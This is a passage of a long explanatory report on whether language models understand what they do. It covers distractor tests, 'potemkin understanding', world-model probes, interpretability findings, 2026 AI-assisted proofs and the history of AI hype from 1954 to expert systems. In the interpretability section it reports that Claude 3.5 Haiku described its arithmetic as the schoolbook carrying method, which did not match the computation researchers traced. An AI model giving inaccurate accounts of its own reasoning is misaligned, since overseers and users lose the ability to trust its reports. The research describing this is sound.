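Apple, where Mirzadeh and most of the team worked, did not release the problems with irrelevant clauses, so other researchers have had to write their own. The most similar tests of 2026 models use logic puzzles. *QMFOL* (2026) compared scores on 576 puzzles with and without 20 irrelevant statements. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors rose only from 2 to 7, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 81 to 135.

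Small models vary just as much. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) gave models a four-step deduction and hid the rules they needed among irrelevant ones. Qwen3.5-9B got every answer right even with 128 irrelevant rules. A version of DeepSeek-R1 that its developers had trained specifically for reasoning did worse, and its accuracy fell to 65% with 64 irrelevant rules. An irrelevant rule in a logic puzzle may also be easier to ignore than a remark about small kiwis, which sounds like a reason to subtract.

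Ordinary conversations contain plenty of irrelevant material, which can make a chatbot's answers worse. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) put unrelated chat in front of questions from 11 benchmarks, and the average score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, fell by 19%. Unrelated documents lowered it by 8%. A user who asks about a tax form at the end of a long chat about holidays may therefore get a worse answer than one who starts a new conversation.

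*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested several degrees of rewording on the same kind of school problem. For GPT-5, set to a medium amount of reasoning, a plain paraphrase lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. A new story with the same numbers, such as a rumour spreading instead of a plague, lowered it by 2.6 points. Combining a new story with other changes, including distractors and altered arithmetic, lowered it by 9.1 points. The researchers had filtered out many of the rewrites that looked easy, so everyday rewording would probably lower accuracy by less than the last two figures.

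### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

People who can correctly explain what a haiku is can usually recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams work on people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and make the same mistake in the haikus they write, so a few well-chosen questions are enough to reveal it.

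Mancoridis and colleagues write *f\** for the correct interpretation of a concept and *F*ₕ for the set of interpretations that humans actually hold. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions for which *f\** is the only interpretation in *F*ₕ that gives all the right answers. If a language model can hold interpretations outside *F*ₕ, it can answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. They call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend.

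"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then use them. The models, all from 2024 or early 2025, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. They defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but did not always use them correctly. GPT-4o, for example, clearly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme.

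After defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40% of the time when they had to produce an example of it, and just as often when they had to edit one. When they had to recognise examples, about 28% of their answers were wrong. The researchers reported this as a failure rate of 0.55 because they doubled the error rate on these questions so that random guessing would score 1.

They also had each model produce an example and later judge, in a separate conversation, whether it was one. On the same doubled scale, GPT-4o scored 0.64 for contradicting itself, which means its two answers clashed about a third of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, scored 0.03, so language models do not have to be this inconsistent.

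Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the same test. They gave examples of mistakes that they thought no person who understood the concept would make. But many students can recite a definition of the sunk cost fallacy and then miss it in a real case. Some of the correct answers were also matters of judgment, such as whether a Reddit post showed a particular psychological bias.

A similar failure appeared in newer models. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) asked three frontier models to work out the physics of an invented world where quantities in four very different areas all decay at the same rate. None passed in 15 trials. Typically, a model named the new law correctly but then used ordinary physics to calculate the answer. The sample was small, and a pass required success at every stage. But because the physics was invented,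 knowledge from textbooks would have been little help.

Sometimes a model seems to have the right knowledge and not use it. One standard test of reasoning about other people's beliefs includes a story about a shopper who picks up a tube of crisps without knowing it has gone mouldy. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, was right 99.4% of the time when asked what the people in such stories knew. When asked which of two things they might do next, it was right only 28.9% of the time, worse than guessing. Reminding the model what the person knew raised this to 63.2%. That resembles Mitchell's student who knows the method but freezes in the exam, though the reminder also does part of the task for the model.

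### Does good prediction require a model of the world?

In a 2023 television interview, Geoffrey Hinton agreed with the usual objection that language models only try to predict the next word, but argued that they have to understand the sentences to do it well. Ilya Sutskever made a similar argument the same year, using the example of a detective novel that ends with the words "the murderer is" and a blank. A reader who has followed the clues, motives and alibis can fill in the name much more reliably than one who knows only which words tend to go together. Mitchell's Yale Review essay quotes Sutskever's conclusion that a network trained to predict the next word is "learning a world model", which covers people's hopes and motivations as well as physical things.

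Understanding would help a model predict text, so training can reward it. But shortcuts help too, so the argument does not show how much understanding training produces. A model that had learned only that the murderer is rarely the first suspect would beat random guessing without following any clues. Researchers have to look inside a network to find out what it has learned.

### What researchers have found inside networks

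*Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, describes a network that learned Othello from lists of moves, without ever seeing a board or a rulebook. The researchers trained a much smaller program, called a probe, to work out from the network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The probe was wrong about fewer than 2% of the squares.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the network's internal activity to match a board with one disc flipped. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. It was therefore using something like a picture of the board to choose its moves, and in that sense it had a world model.

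A network's internal model can be much worse than its answers suggest. The network trained on New York taxi routes gave almost perfect directions at first. Its accuracy fell to 67% when Vafa and colleagues closed 1% of the streets, though a driver with an accurate map could have found a way around the closures.

In 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before the model wrote a second line to rhyme with "grab it", researchers found activity inside it representing "rabbit". When they suppressed this activity, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted the concept "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green". The model still produced one token at a time, but it had chosen the end of the line in advance and wrote the rest to fit.

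In the same study, researchers traced how the model added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the total, while another computed the last digit, 5, from 6 + 9 = 15. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1, which didn't match the calculation they had traced.

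This result complicates both sides of the argument, because the model did more than repeat a memorised sum but described its own method fluently and inaccurately. Anthropic reported that its tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, so these cases do not show how often a model plans or calculates like this.

One study has looked inside a network for the cause of the kiwi mistake. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, examined Llama-3.3-70B, a network with 80 layers of calculation. One of their problems concerns ducks that lay 16 eggs a day. Their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The network went through four stages:

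1. By layer 22, it had dropped the story and kept an outline of the problem.
2. By layer 36, it had settled on which operations to perform: subtract twice, then multiply.
3. At layer 40, it filled in the numbers, (16 − 3 − 4) × 2.
4. By layer 80, it had the answer, 18.

An irrelevant clause disrupted the second stage. The network typically interpreted the story correctly and could do the arithmetic, but its plan included an unnecessary operation, such as subtracting small kiwis. When Qu and Gomes strengthened 134 small components that had been counteracting the wrong plan, the model solved 51% of the problems it had previously got wrong. Strengthening a similar number of randomly chosen components fixed 19%. The mistake therefore seems to be a local fault in an orderly process, at least in this model and on this kind of problem.

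### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics now provides the strongest evidence that AI systems can do more than sound fluent. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. According to Live Science's article *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can give infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

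On November 20, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof of blow-up without any outside force. They had relied heavily on AI to produce it. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their earlier, unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute affects how much credit OpenAI's agents should get for the central idea, but not whether the proof is correct.

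Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog. The question had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The formulas look almost the same, but the proofs show that the permanent of a large grid, unlike the determinant, can't be computed with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications.

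These results come with versions that a computer can check. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier steps, so persuasive wording has no effect. People still need to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original question, but that takes much less work than checking the proof.

If understanding means doing a task well across variations, AI systems understand some advanced mathematics very well. A proof is weaker evidence of how a system represents fluids, and no evidence of whether it experiences anything.

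### How abilities can be jagged

"Jagged intelligence" means being excellent at some tasks and poor at others that people find similar or easier. The same system can find a proof that experts missed and miscount kiwis. These results conflict only if being good at one task implies being good at the other.

A question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away spread online in early 2026. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that nearly every major model failed, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* quotes one model's argument that starting the car and finding a space would take longer than walking. That would be good advice for an errand that didn't require the car. But the question became famous because models fail it,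 so it is hardly a fair sample of everyday questions.

Training may explain part of the pattern. Developers can use automatic checkers to reward millions of correct solutions in mathematics and code, but nobody has a comparable checker for common sense about errands. Sutskever, who argues that these networks learn a model of the world, still thinks there is a deeper problem. According to Mitchell's essay, he said in late 2025 that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that there is no easy fix.

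Another reason is that a research project can give the same kind of model many attempts at a problem and check each one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular proof, and that a checker rejects every failed attempt. In 10,000 independent attempts, the model would find about ten correct proofs, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 22,000. A chatbot user who asks whether to drive to the car wash gets one attempt and no checker. OpenAI's agents did not simply repeat independent attempts, but if all 10,000 ran for the full 88 hours, they did about a century of work in total.

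### Which sceptical claims events have overtaken

Some claims from 2020 to 2024 no longer hold, including the claim that language models can only recombine what they have read. It was reasonable to suspect memorisation in 2023. Mitchell's essay describes how GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. But a model has since produced a new proof, which it could not have memorised because nobody had written it before.

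The related slogan that a language model is "the average of the internet" is also inaccurate. Lin explains that a model learns a range of possible continuations and that developers can choose how to draw from it, so bland text is largely the result of a product decision. Lin also notes that several slogans began as narrower arguments. The criticisms of cost and bias that came with "stochastic parrots" do not depend on what models can prove.

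The general claim that language models cannot reason is also out of date, unless "reason" means something that no written proof could demonstrate. Mirzadeh and colleagues limited their claim to the models of their time, but people often repeat it without that limit. Their narrower finding, that irrelevant details can cause a model to fail, still holds for many models but barely holds for some of the best.

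Nobody has properly tested LeCun and Browning's 2022 claim about systems trained on language alone. Leading models also learn from other kinds of data, so their successes and failures don't show whether it is true.

### What remains disputed

Researchers still disagree about grounding, the link between words and the things they refer to. A model that has processed millions of photographs of bears has some such link, but it has never been frightened by a bear or had a reason to run from one. Mitchell's essay stresses that people come to understand the world partly by being curious, acting on it and caring what happens to them. People who think meaning depends on such things will not change their minds because of a better test score, while those who think it lies in using words correctly may feel that nothing is missing.

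The dispute is over how much consistency understanding requires. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models descriptions of people standing in a line, then asked whether one person was in front of another. In a second version, they changed sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy" and shuffled the order. GPT-5.4, set to high reasoning effort, was almost perfect on both versions for lines of up to 1,024 people. With 2,048 people, it got 94% right on the original version and 65% on the second.

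Jiang and Zhai take competence to mean applying a rule correctly regardless of the problem's length or wording, and by that standard GPT-5.4 does not have it. Most people would fail this standard too, since few could work through 2,047 sentences without a mistake. But a person who understood the rule would not normally do so much worse just because half the sentences used "behind". The longest test also presented the problems differently from the shorter ones, so length may not be the only cause of the drop.

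Researchers disagree about whether human understanding is the right standard. *CogGym* (2026) compared models' answers with people's answers in published psychology experiments. Across 15 experiments, the original participants' answers had an average squared correlation of 0.84 with those of a new group of people and 0.62 with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro. A value of 1 means that two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly. Gemini and Claude Opus 4.7 tended to match people in the same experiments and differ from them in the same ones.

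A lower figure does not necessarily mean worse thinking, because a model that avoided a common human mistake would also match people less well. A pocket calculator does not add the way people do, but people still trust its answers. The difference matters more with chatbots because people expect them to fail where a person would.

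## What was promised and what followed from 1954 to 1974?

Researchers who warn about chatbots often add that people have overestimated AI before, usually citing the first two decades of AI research. Many predictions from those years did fail, but they came from different kinds of people, some were much further off than others, and some of the best-known quotations are unreliable.

### Sixty sentences of Russian

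On January 7, 1954, at IBM's New York headquarters, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into a machine, and a computer printed them in English. One translation read, "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The demonstration, a joint project of IBM and Georgetown University, was front-page news the next day. Hutchins writes in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that it was probably the first time most people had heard of a computer being used for anything but calculation.

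The program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings. One rule chose between two translations by checking the next entry. With this rule, the program translated the stem *ugl-* as "coal" if the ending was *-ya* and as "angle" if it was *-a*. Another rule swapped two neighbouring words, which turned *gyeneral mayor* into "major general".

Hutchins (2004) explains how much the designers had left out. No Russian entry had more than two English translations, and the rules let the program check only adjacent items. The 60 or so sentences included no questions or negatives. Most were about chemistry, and the program could have handled more chemistry sentences of the same pattern. For the other subjects, the designers had written dictionary entries to suit the particular sentences, so there was no way to extend the program to ordinary Russian.

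Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, told reporters that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. But he forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" computers might well be translating in important fields of several languages. He estimated that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, which is 80 times the vocabulary of the demonstration with only about 17 times as many rules.

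Journalists repeated these forecasts, and at least one seems to have added to them. Earl Ubell of the New York Herald Tribune wrote that the machine would eventually translate "She taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework". Hutchins did not find this prediction in any other newspaper and thinks it was probably Ubell's own.

Georgetown received no government support for further work until June 1956, when the Central Intelligence Agency funded it through the National Science Foundation. Soviet interest in machine translation seems to have prompted the grant. The enlarged team studied the 1954 method for a few months and then abandoned it.

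### What the ALPAC committee found

In 1964 the US agencies that funded machine translation research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to review it. Two of the committee's members had worked in the field and become disillusioned. The committee concluded in 1966 that no machine had translated general scientific text without human help, and that none would do so soon.

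The National Academies' *The Present State of Machine Translation*, a chapter of the ALPAC report, describes a test in which people read Russian physics papers in translation. Readers of unedited machine output were 21% slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. In samples printed in the chapter, one system translated the cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics", because Russian uses the same words for both, and another translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". The committee noted that the 1954 sentences were more readable than these later ones, and called such early results "deceptively encouraging".

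Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that this comparison was unfair because the newer systems had to translate articles they hadn't been prepared for, whereas the 1954 team had chosen its sentences and written its program together. His objection is a good defence of the newer systems, and it also explains why the demonstration misled people.

In its verdict on funding, the committee considered the supply of translators as well as the poor quality of machine translations. It looked only at the US government's need for Russian documents, and it found no shortage of translators. One agency had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee said the government had spent some $20 million on machine translation and related subjects, although Hutchins puts spending on the American research itself nearer $12 million or $13 million. Nelson (1967), writing in Science, suggested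 that the committee's report might give machine translation "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". After the report, large-scale US funding stopped for about twenty years.

The research was still useful to linguists, most of whom had believed that ordinary sentences have only one possible grammatical structure. As the National Academies' *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics* explains, programs that listed every structure a grammar allowed showed that many sentences have several.

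Victor Yngve, who ran MIT's translation project, had concluded by 1964 that machines would not translate adequately until they could "understand" the text. Chatbots now translate scientific articles well. Either they understand the articles, if understanding means doing a task well, or translation requires less understanding than Yngve thought.

### The perceptron

In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and the US Navy, which funded the work, showed reporters a program called the perceptron. It ran on an IBM computer and, after about 50 attempts, learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

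A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. When the output is wrong, a simple procedure adjusts the weights. Today's language models are much larger networks built partly on the same idea.

The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Rosenblatt made large claims too. In his laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) announced a machine that would perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes him as saying it would be possible to build conscious brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line. The Times had reported him making the weaker claim that this was possible "in principle", but retellings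 often omit those two words.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, both at MIT, published a book of proofs about what simple perceptrons cannot do. The easiest case involves two lights and a perceptron that should output "yes" only when exactly one is on. The perceptron's weights are *a* and *b*, and its threshold is *t*.

- With both lights off, the total is 0 and the answer must be "no", so *t* is at least 0.
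- With one light on, the answer must be "yes", so *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*.
- With both on, the answer must be "no", so *a* + *b* cannot be more than *t*.

But if *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*, their sum is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*. The conditions contradict one another, so training cannot find weights that work. A network with an extra layer can solve the problem, but researchers did not yet have a good way to train one.

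The Times had also reported a prediction that later perceptrons would recognise people and instantly translate speech. A program that could tell left from right was no evidence that these abilities were close, and they took about half a century to develop. Rosenblatt had still chosen a promising method, since neural networks now do both.

### Simon and Newell's ten-year forecasts

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell also had a real success behind them. With the programmer Clifford Shaw, they had written the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on the foundations of mathematics. In a talk in November 1957, published the following year, they announced that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create". They then made four forecasts for the next ten years:

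| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in May 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra from the 1930s, in 1996; AI systems proved much more important theorems in 2026 |
| A computer will write music that critics consider to have real aesthetic value | No clear date; in the 1990s a program by the composer David Cope wrote a piece that an audience mistook for Bach |
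| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | Has not happened |

The chess forecast is the easiest to check. It came true in 1997, about thirty years after the deadline, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match. Deep Blue had won a single game against him in 1996 but lost that match. The date for the theorem forecast depends on which theorems count as important and whether "discover" includes solving problems that people had posed, such as the Robbins question and the famous problems that AI systems solved in 2026. Many psychologists did come to describe the mind as processing information, but most of their theories are not programs.

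Simon went further in 1960, forecasting that machines would be able to replace people in every job in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". The historian Thomas Haigh quotes the forecast in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a column in Communications of the ACM. Simon expected more people to work as "mahouts [elephant drivers] and wheelbarrow pushers" and fewer as scientists and executives. In 1985 machines still could not do most of the jobs in an organisation.

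A late success could also mean less than people had expected. In the 1950s and 1960s many people associated chess with high intelligence, and a 1952 *Scientific American* article suggested that research on games could lead to machines that made business and military decisions. Haigh notes in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* that computers eventually mastered chess with techniques that had little relevance to other tasks.

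### What Hubert Dreyfus got right and wrong

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that had employed Newell and Simon. He looked at game playing, translation, problem solving and pattern recognition. In each field, he found that researchers had made quick progress on simple cases and then slowed down, but still treated the early results as the start of a steady advance. Dreyfus later compared this to believing that someone who climbs a tree is making progress towards the moon.

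In 1960, the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel pointed out that a translation program would struggle with "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for a toy box. A reader knows that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Adding words and grammar rules to the Georgetown program would not have supplied that knowledge, so its success with 60 sentences did not show how much work remained.

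This is a strong argument against extrapolating from a first success, but we can't use it to tell which first successes will lead no further. Networks trained to predict the next word also produced unimpressive results at first, and they improved much more than most researchers expected.

Dreyfus's second argument was about how people think. He believed that a skilled person notices what matters in a situation without checking every possibility, copes with ambiguity and relies on experience that nobody could write down as rules. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he concluded that programs made of explicit rules would not achieve general intelligence. He was largely right about how hard it is to put common sense into rules. Haigh says that AI researchers paid more attention to representing knowledge in the 1970s partly in response to critics such as Dreyfus and Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote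 ELIZA. But many AI researchers treated Dreyfus as an outcast at the time.

In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that programs could not yet play even amateur chess, and mentioned one that had lost to a ten-year-old. Two years later an MIT program called Mac Hack beat him. He replied that he had only described the programs of 1965, which was true. But he had also argued that strong players see where to look on the board, and that programs that simply searched through moves would be severely limited without this ability. Deep Blue later searched about 200 million positions a second and beat the world champion. Dreyfus may well have been right about how people play chess, but a machine could win without playing the same way.

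His criticism of explicit rules applies less directly to modern chatbots, because nobody writes the rules that a neural network follows. It therefore does not show that chatbots must fail, and their successes do not refute it.

### SHRDLU and its table of blocks

Around 1970, Terry Winograd at MIT wrote a program called SHRDLU that seemed to understand language, at least in a very small world. It controlled a simulated robot arm above a table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. A user could type an instruction to find a block taller than the one the arm was holding and put it into the box, and the program would work out which block "it" meant. If the user asked for "the pyramid" when there were several, the program asked which one. It could also explain why it had moved a block. A user could define a "steeple" as two green cubes with a pyramid on top, then tell the program to build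 one.

ELIZA could only rearrange a user's words, but SHRDLU kept a record of where every object was. It turned each sentence into a procedure and ran that procedure on the record. This gave it a world model, and within its tiny world it understood instructions in the sense that it could carry out many variations of them correctly.

Minsky and Papert hoped that researchers could learn to build broader intelligence by starting with "micro-worlds" like SHRDLU's. But that world was simple enough for Winograd to describe completely. The philosopher John Haugeland later imagined offering the program a water pistol in exchange for a block. The word "trade" was not in its vocabulary, and explaining it would involve owning things, wanting them and agreeing to give them up. SHRDLU's world included none of these concepts, and adding each one would have required adding many more.

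Even within its tabletop world, the program was less robust than the published conversation suggested. Winograd recalled in a later interview that he had worked through that conversation line by line. He said that similar questions would probably have worked, but that he had never tried to make the program good enough for other people to use. Researchers failed to extend it to the everyday world, and Winograd became a critic of the approach.

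### The Lighthill report and its critics

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of AI by James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician from outside the field. Lighthill divided AI into three parts. He supported practical automation and the use of computers to study the brain, but thought work meant to connect the two, such as building general-purpose robots, had failed to deliver what researchers had promised.

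His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities grows much faster than the size of a problem. A program that considers 10 options at each of 5 steps has 100,000 sequences to search, and with 10 steps it has 10 billion. A method that works well on a small demonstration can be useless on a slightly larger problem, however fast the computer. Theoretical work in the 1970s supported this concern by showing that many of the problems AI researchers cared about belong to a class for which nobody knows a generally fast method.

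The council published replies with the report. Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, defended the field. His colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins argued that its main value was scientific and called this kind of research "cognitive science". Michie and John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, also debated Lighthill on BBC television. McCarthy wrote in a 1974 review that Lighthill had missed the point of AI, which was to study intelligent problem-solving in its own right, whether in people or machines.

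McCarthy nevertheless admitted that much AI research had what he called the "Look ma, no hands" disease. Someone would get a computer to do something new and publish the fact without identifying a mechanism that others could use. His criticism resembled Lighthill's complaint about promises and the later warnings by Brooks and Mitchell about inferring competence from performance.

According to Haigh, the council commissioned Lighthill's report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. That is a reason to be careful with Lighthill's judgement of the field as a whole, but it does not affect the arithmetic of the combinatorial explosion.

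### Was there a "first AI winter"?

In the usual account, which Bender also gives, researchers promised too much, the ALPAC and Lighthill reports exposed the failure, and governments cut funding. Many histories call the period from 1974 to 1980 the first "AI winter". Haigh argues that this winter is largely a later invention, encouraged by online summaries.

His best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American computing society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978, supposedly the depth of the AI winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became more common in books during the 1970s, and nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's 1977 international conference.

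Haigh acknowledges that some laboratories lost money. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, had given large sums to a few places such as MIT and Stanford without holding a formal competition or requiring specific results. Haigh writes that in 1973 Congress barred the agency from funding research without a direct military purpose, mainly because of worries about military influence on universities. Cuts after that date are therefore weak evidence that funders were disappointed with AI. The people at these famous laboratories also gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs, so later historians could easily assume that the whole field had the same bad years. TWiT, a podcast network that interviewed Haigh, uses the word "frost" to summarise his view of what happened to funding at the elite laboratories.

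The membership figures are convincing evidence that interest in AI grew, but they are weak evidence about funding. According to one account Haigh repeats, ARPA spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together, so total funding could have fallen while thousands of people joined a society. Haigh gives no figures for total spending. On the evidence he gives, the 1970s were bad for machine translation in America, for Michie's laboratory and perhaps for a few elite American centres, but the field as a whole did not collapse.

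### What the public believed in 1963

In 1970, Robert Lee published the results of a 1963 national survey of American adults' beliefs about computers. He found two sets of beliefs, one about the computer as a useful tool and the other about it as an "awesome thinking machine". The two were largely independent, so the same person could hold both.

*ENIAC* (Martin, 1995) lists statements that made up the second image, including that computers "can think like a human being thinks" and that "there is no limit to what these machines can do". Both were false of the computers of 1963, so people who agreed with them were overestimating what computers could do or understand. Other statements described the machines as "strange and frightening" or so amazing that they "stagger your imagination". These express feelings, so someone could agree with them while knowing exactly what a computer could do.

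Martin says significant numbers of people still agreed with such statements in surveys up to 1991, but gives no percentages. The survey therefore shows that some Americans accepted this image of computers, but not that most did. It was also about computers in general, and few respondents would have seen an AI program.

### Who started the overestimates?

Martin blames the press. When the US Army unveiled ENIAC, an early electronic computer, in 1946, one newspaper ran a headline that it "Thinks Faster than Einstein". Experts tried to correct such exaggerations. ENIAC's co-inventor John Mauchly explained that the machine did not replace original human thought, and the British physicist Douglas Hartree wrote to the London Times to complain about the phrase "electronic brain". But Martin did not compare what individuals had read with what they believed, so her evidence cannot show how much the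 headlines influenced the public.

By the 1950s researchers were helping create the same image. For *Imagining the thinking machine*, Simone Natale and Andrea Ballatore closely read about 100 articles each from Scientific American and New Scientist, published between 1950 and 1975. They found leading researchers comparing computers with brains and presenting current failures as problems that would soon disappear. The mathematician John Kemeny, for instance, wrote in 1955 that one could imagine a mechanical counterpart for every human activity.

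Sceptical experts wrote for these magazines too. The physicist Louis Ridenour calculated in 1951 that a machine as complex as the brain, built with the vacuum tubes of the time, would fill a skyscraper and need the power of Niagara Falls to run it and all the water of the falls to cool it.

The major forecasts of the first wave came mostly from researchers and the organisations behind them, and there is little sign that the public started any of them. Dostert and IBM predicted when machine translation would arrive, Rosenblatt and the Navy described a perceptron that would be conscious, and Simon made the forecasts about chess and jobs. Journalists spread these claims and sometimes exaggerated them. Funders gave researchers a reason to be optimistic, because AI had few products to sell and, as Haigh argues, depended on persuading a few wealthy sponsors that spectacular success was near.

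But some of the most quotable evidence against the researchers is doubtful. In November 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying this, so it is poor evidence of what he believed. The popular story that a translation program turned "the spirit is willing but the flesh is weak" into a remark about vodka and meat is probably a joke, since nobody has traced it to a real program.

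Nobody disputes that Minsky wrote in a 1967 textbook that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. That meant by the 1990s, much later than the forecast in Life, but the problem was still unsolved then.

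## What happened in the expert-systems boom and the decades after it?

The expert-systems boom started from programs that did useful work, whereas the best-known forecasts of AI's first two decades had rested on small demonstrations. During the 1970s, many researchers turned from general methods of reasoning to specialist knowledge. They wrote expert systems, which apply rules from human experts to give advice in one narrow field. Companies and governments spent heavily on them in the 1980s, but much of that support was gone by the early 1990s.

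### How an expert system works

Suppose a garage wants a program that advises drivers whose cars won't start. A programmer interviews a mechanic and writes three rules:

1. If the engine does not turn and the headlights are dim, the battery is flat.
2. If the battery is flat and more than five years old, replace it.
3. If the battery is flat and no more than five years old, recharge it.

These rules form the knowledge base. The inference engine, a separate part of the program, applies them to a particular car. It can work backwards from a possible conclusion. To find out whether the driver should replace the battery, it starts with rule 2, which requires a flat battery, and then uses rule 1, which lists the signs of one. The program therefore asks whether the engine turns and whether the headlights are dim. If the answers point to a flat battery, it asks how old the battery is. If the battery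 is seven years old, the program recommends a new one, and if the driver asks why, it can print the two rules it used.

Suppose the starter motor has broken and mud covers the headlights. The program will still identify the battery as the cause, because it has no rule about mud. A mechanic would wipe the lights. The programmer can add a rule for this case, but nobody can list every case in advance. Changing the rules also creates mistakes. If longer-lasting batteries come out and the programmer raises the limit in rule 2 to eight years but forgets to change rule 3, the program will give no advice about a six-year-old battery.

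### MYCIN's test scores

MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis. Five specialists on Stanford's faculty, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student prescribed treatment from the same written summaries as the program. The researchers also included the treatment each patient had received. Eight outside specialists then judged all the prescriptions without knowing that some came from a computer.

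The judges found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%, and the student scored 30%. The best specialist scored 62.5%, two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN, so the test is good evidence that the program matched the specialists but weak evidence that it was better. It was still far better evidence than a fluent conversation, because the judges could not favour either side and a doctor who did not know MYCIN's methods had picked the cases.

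But the test covered one decision. Someone else had already examined the patient and written the summary.

Hospitals never used MYCIN for routine care. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, attributes this mostly to practical problems. A consultation could take half an hour or more, and doctors would have had to type in laboratory results that other computers already held. Most doctors were also satisfied with their own choice of antibiotics. Active work on the program stopped in 1978, and within five years new drugs had made its knowledge badly out of date.

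The chapter also explains how MYCIN could "appear to converse in English" with rather simple techniques. The program asked nearly all the questions, and most needed only a one- or two-word reply, so it never had to interpret a doctor's own description of a patient. The developers' next system, ONCOCIN, advised on chemotherapy and took five to seven minutes to use. Doctors at a Stanford cancer clinic began using it on a limited scale in 1981.

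### What XCON saved and what it cost

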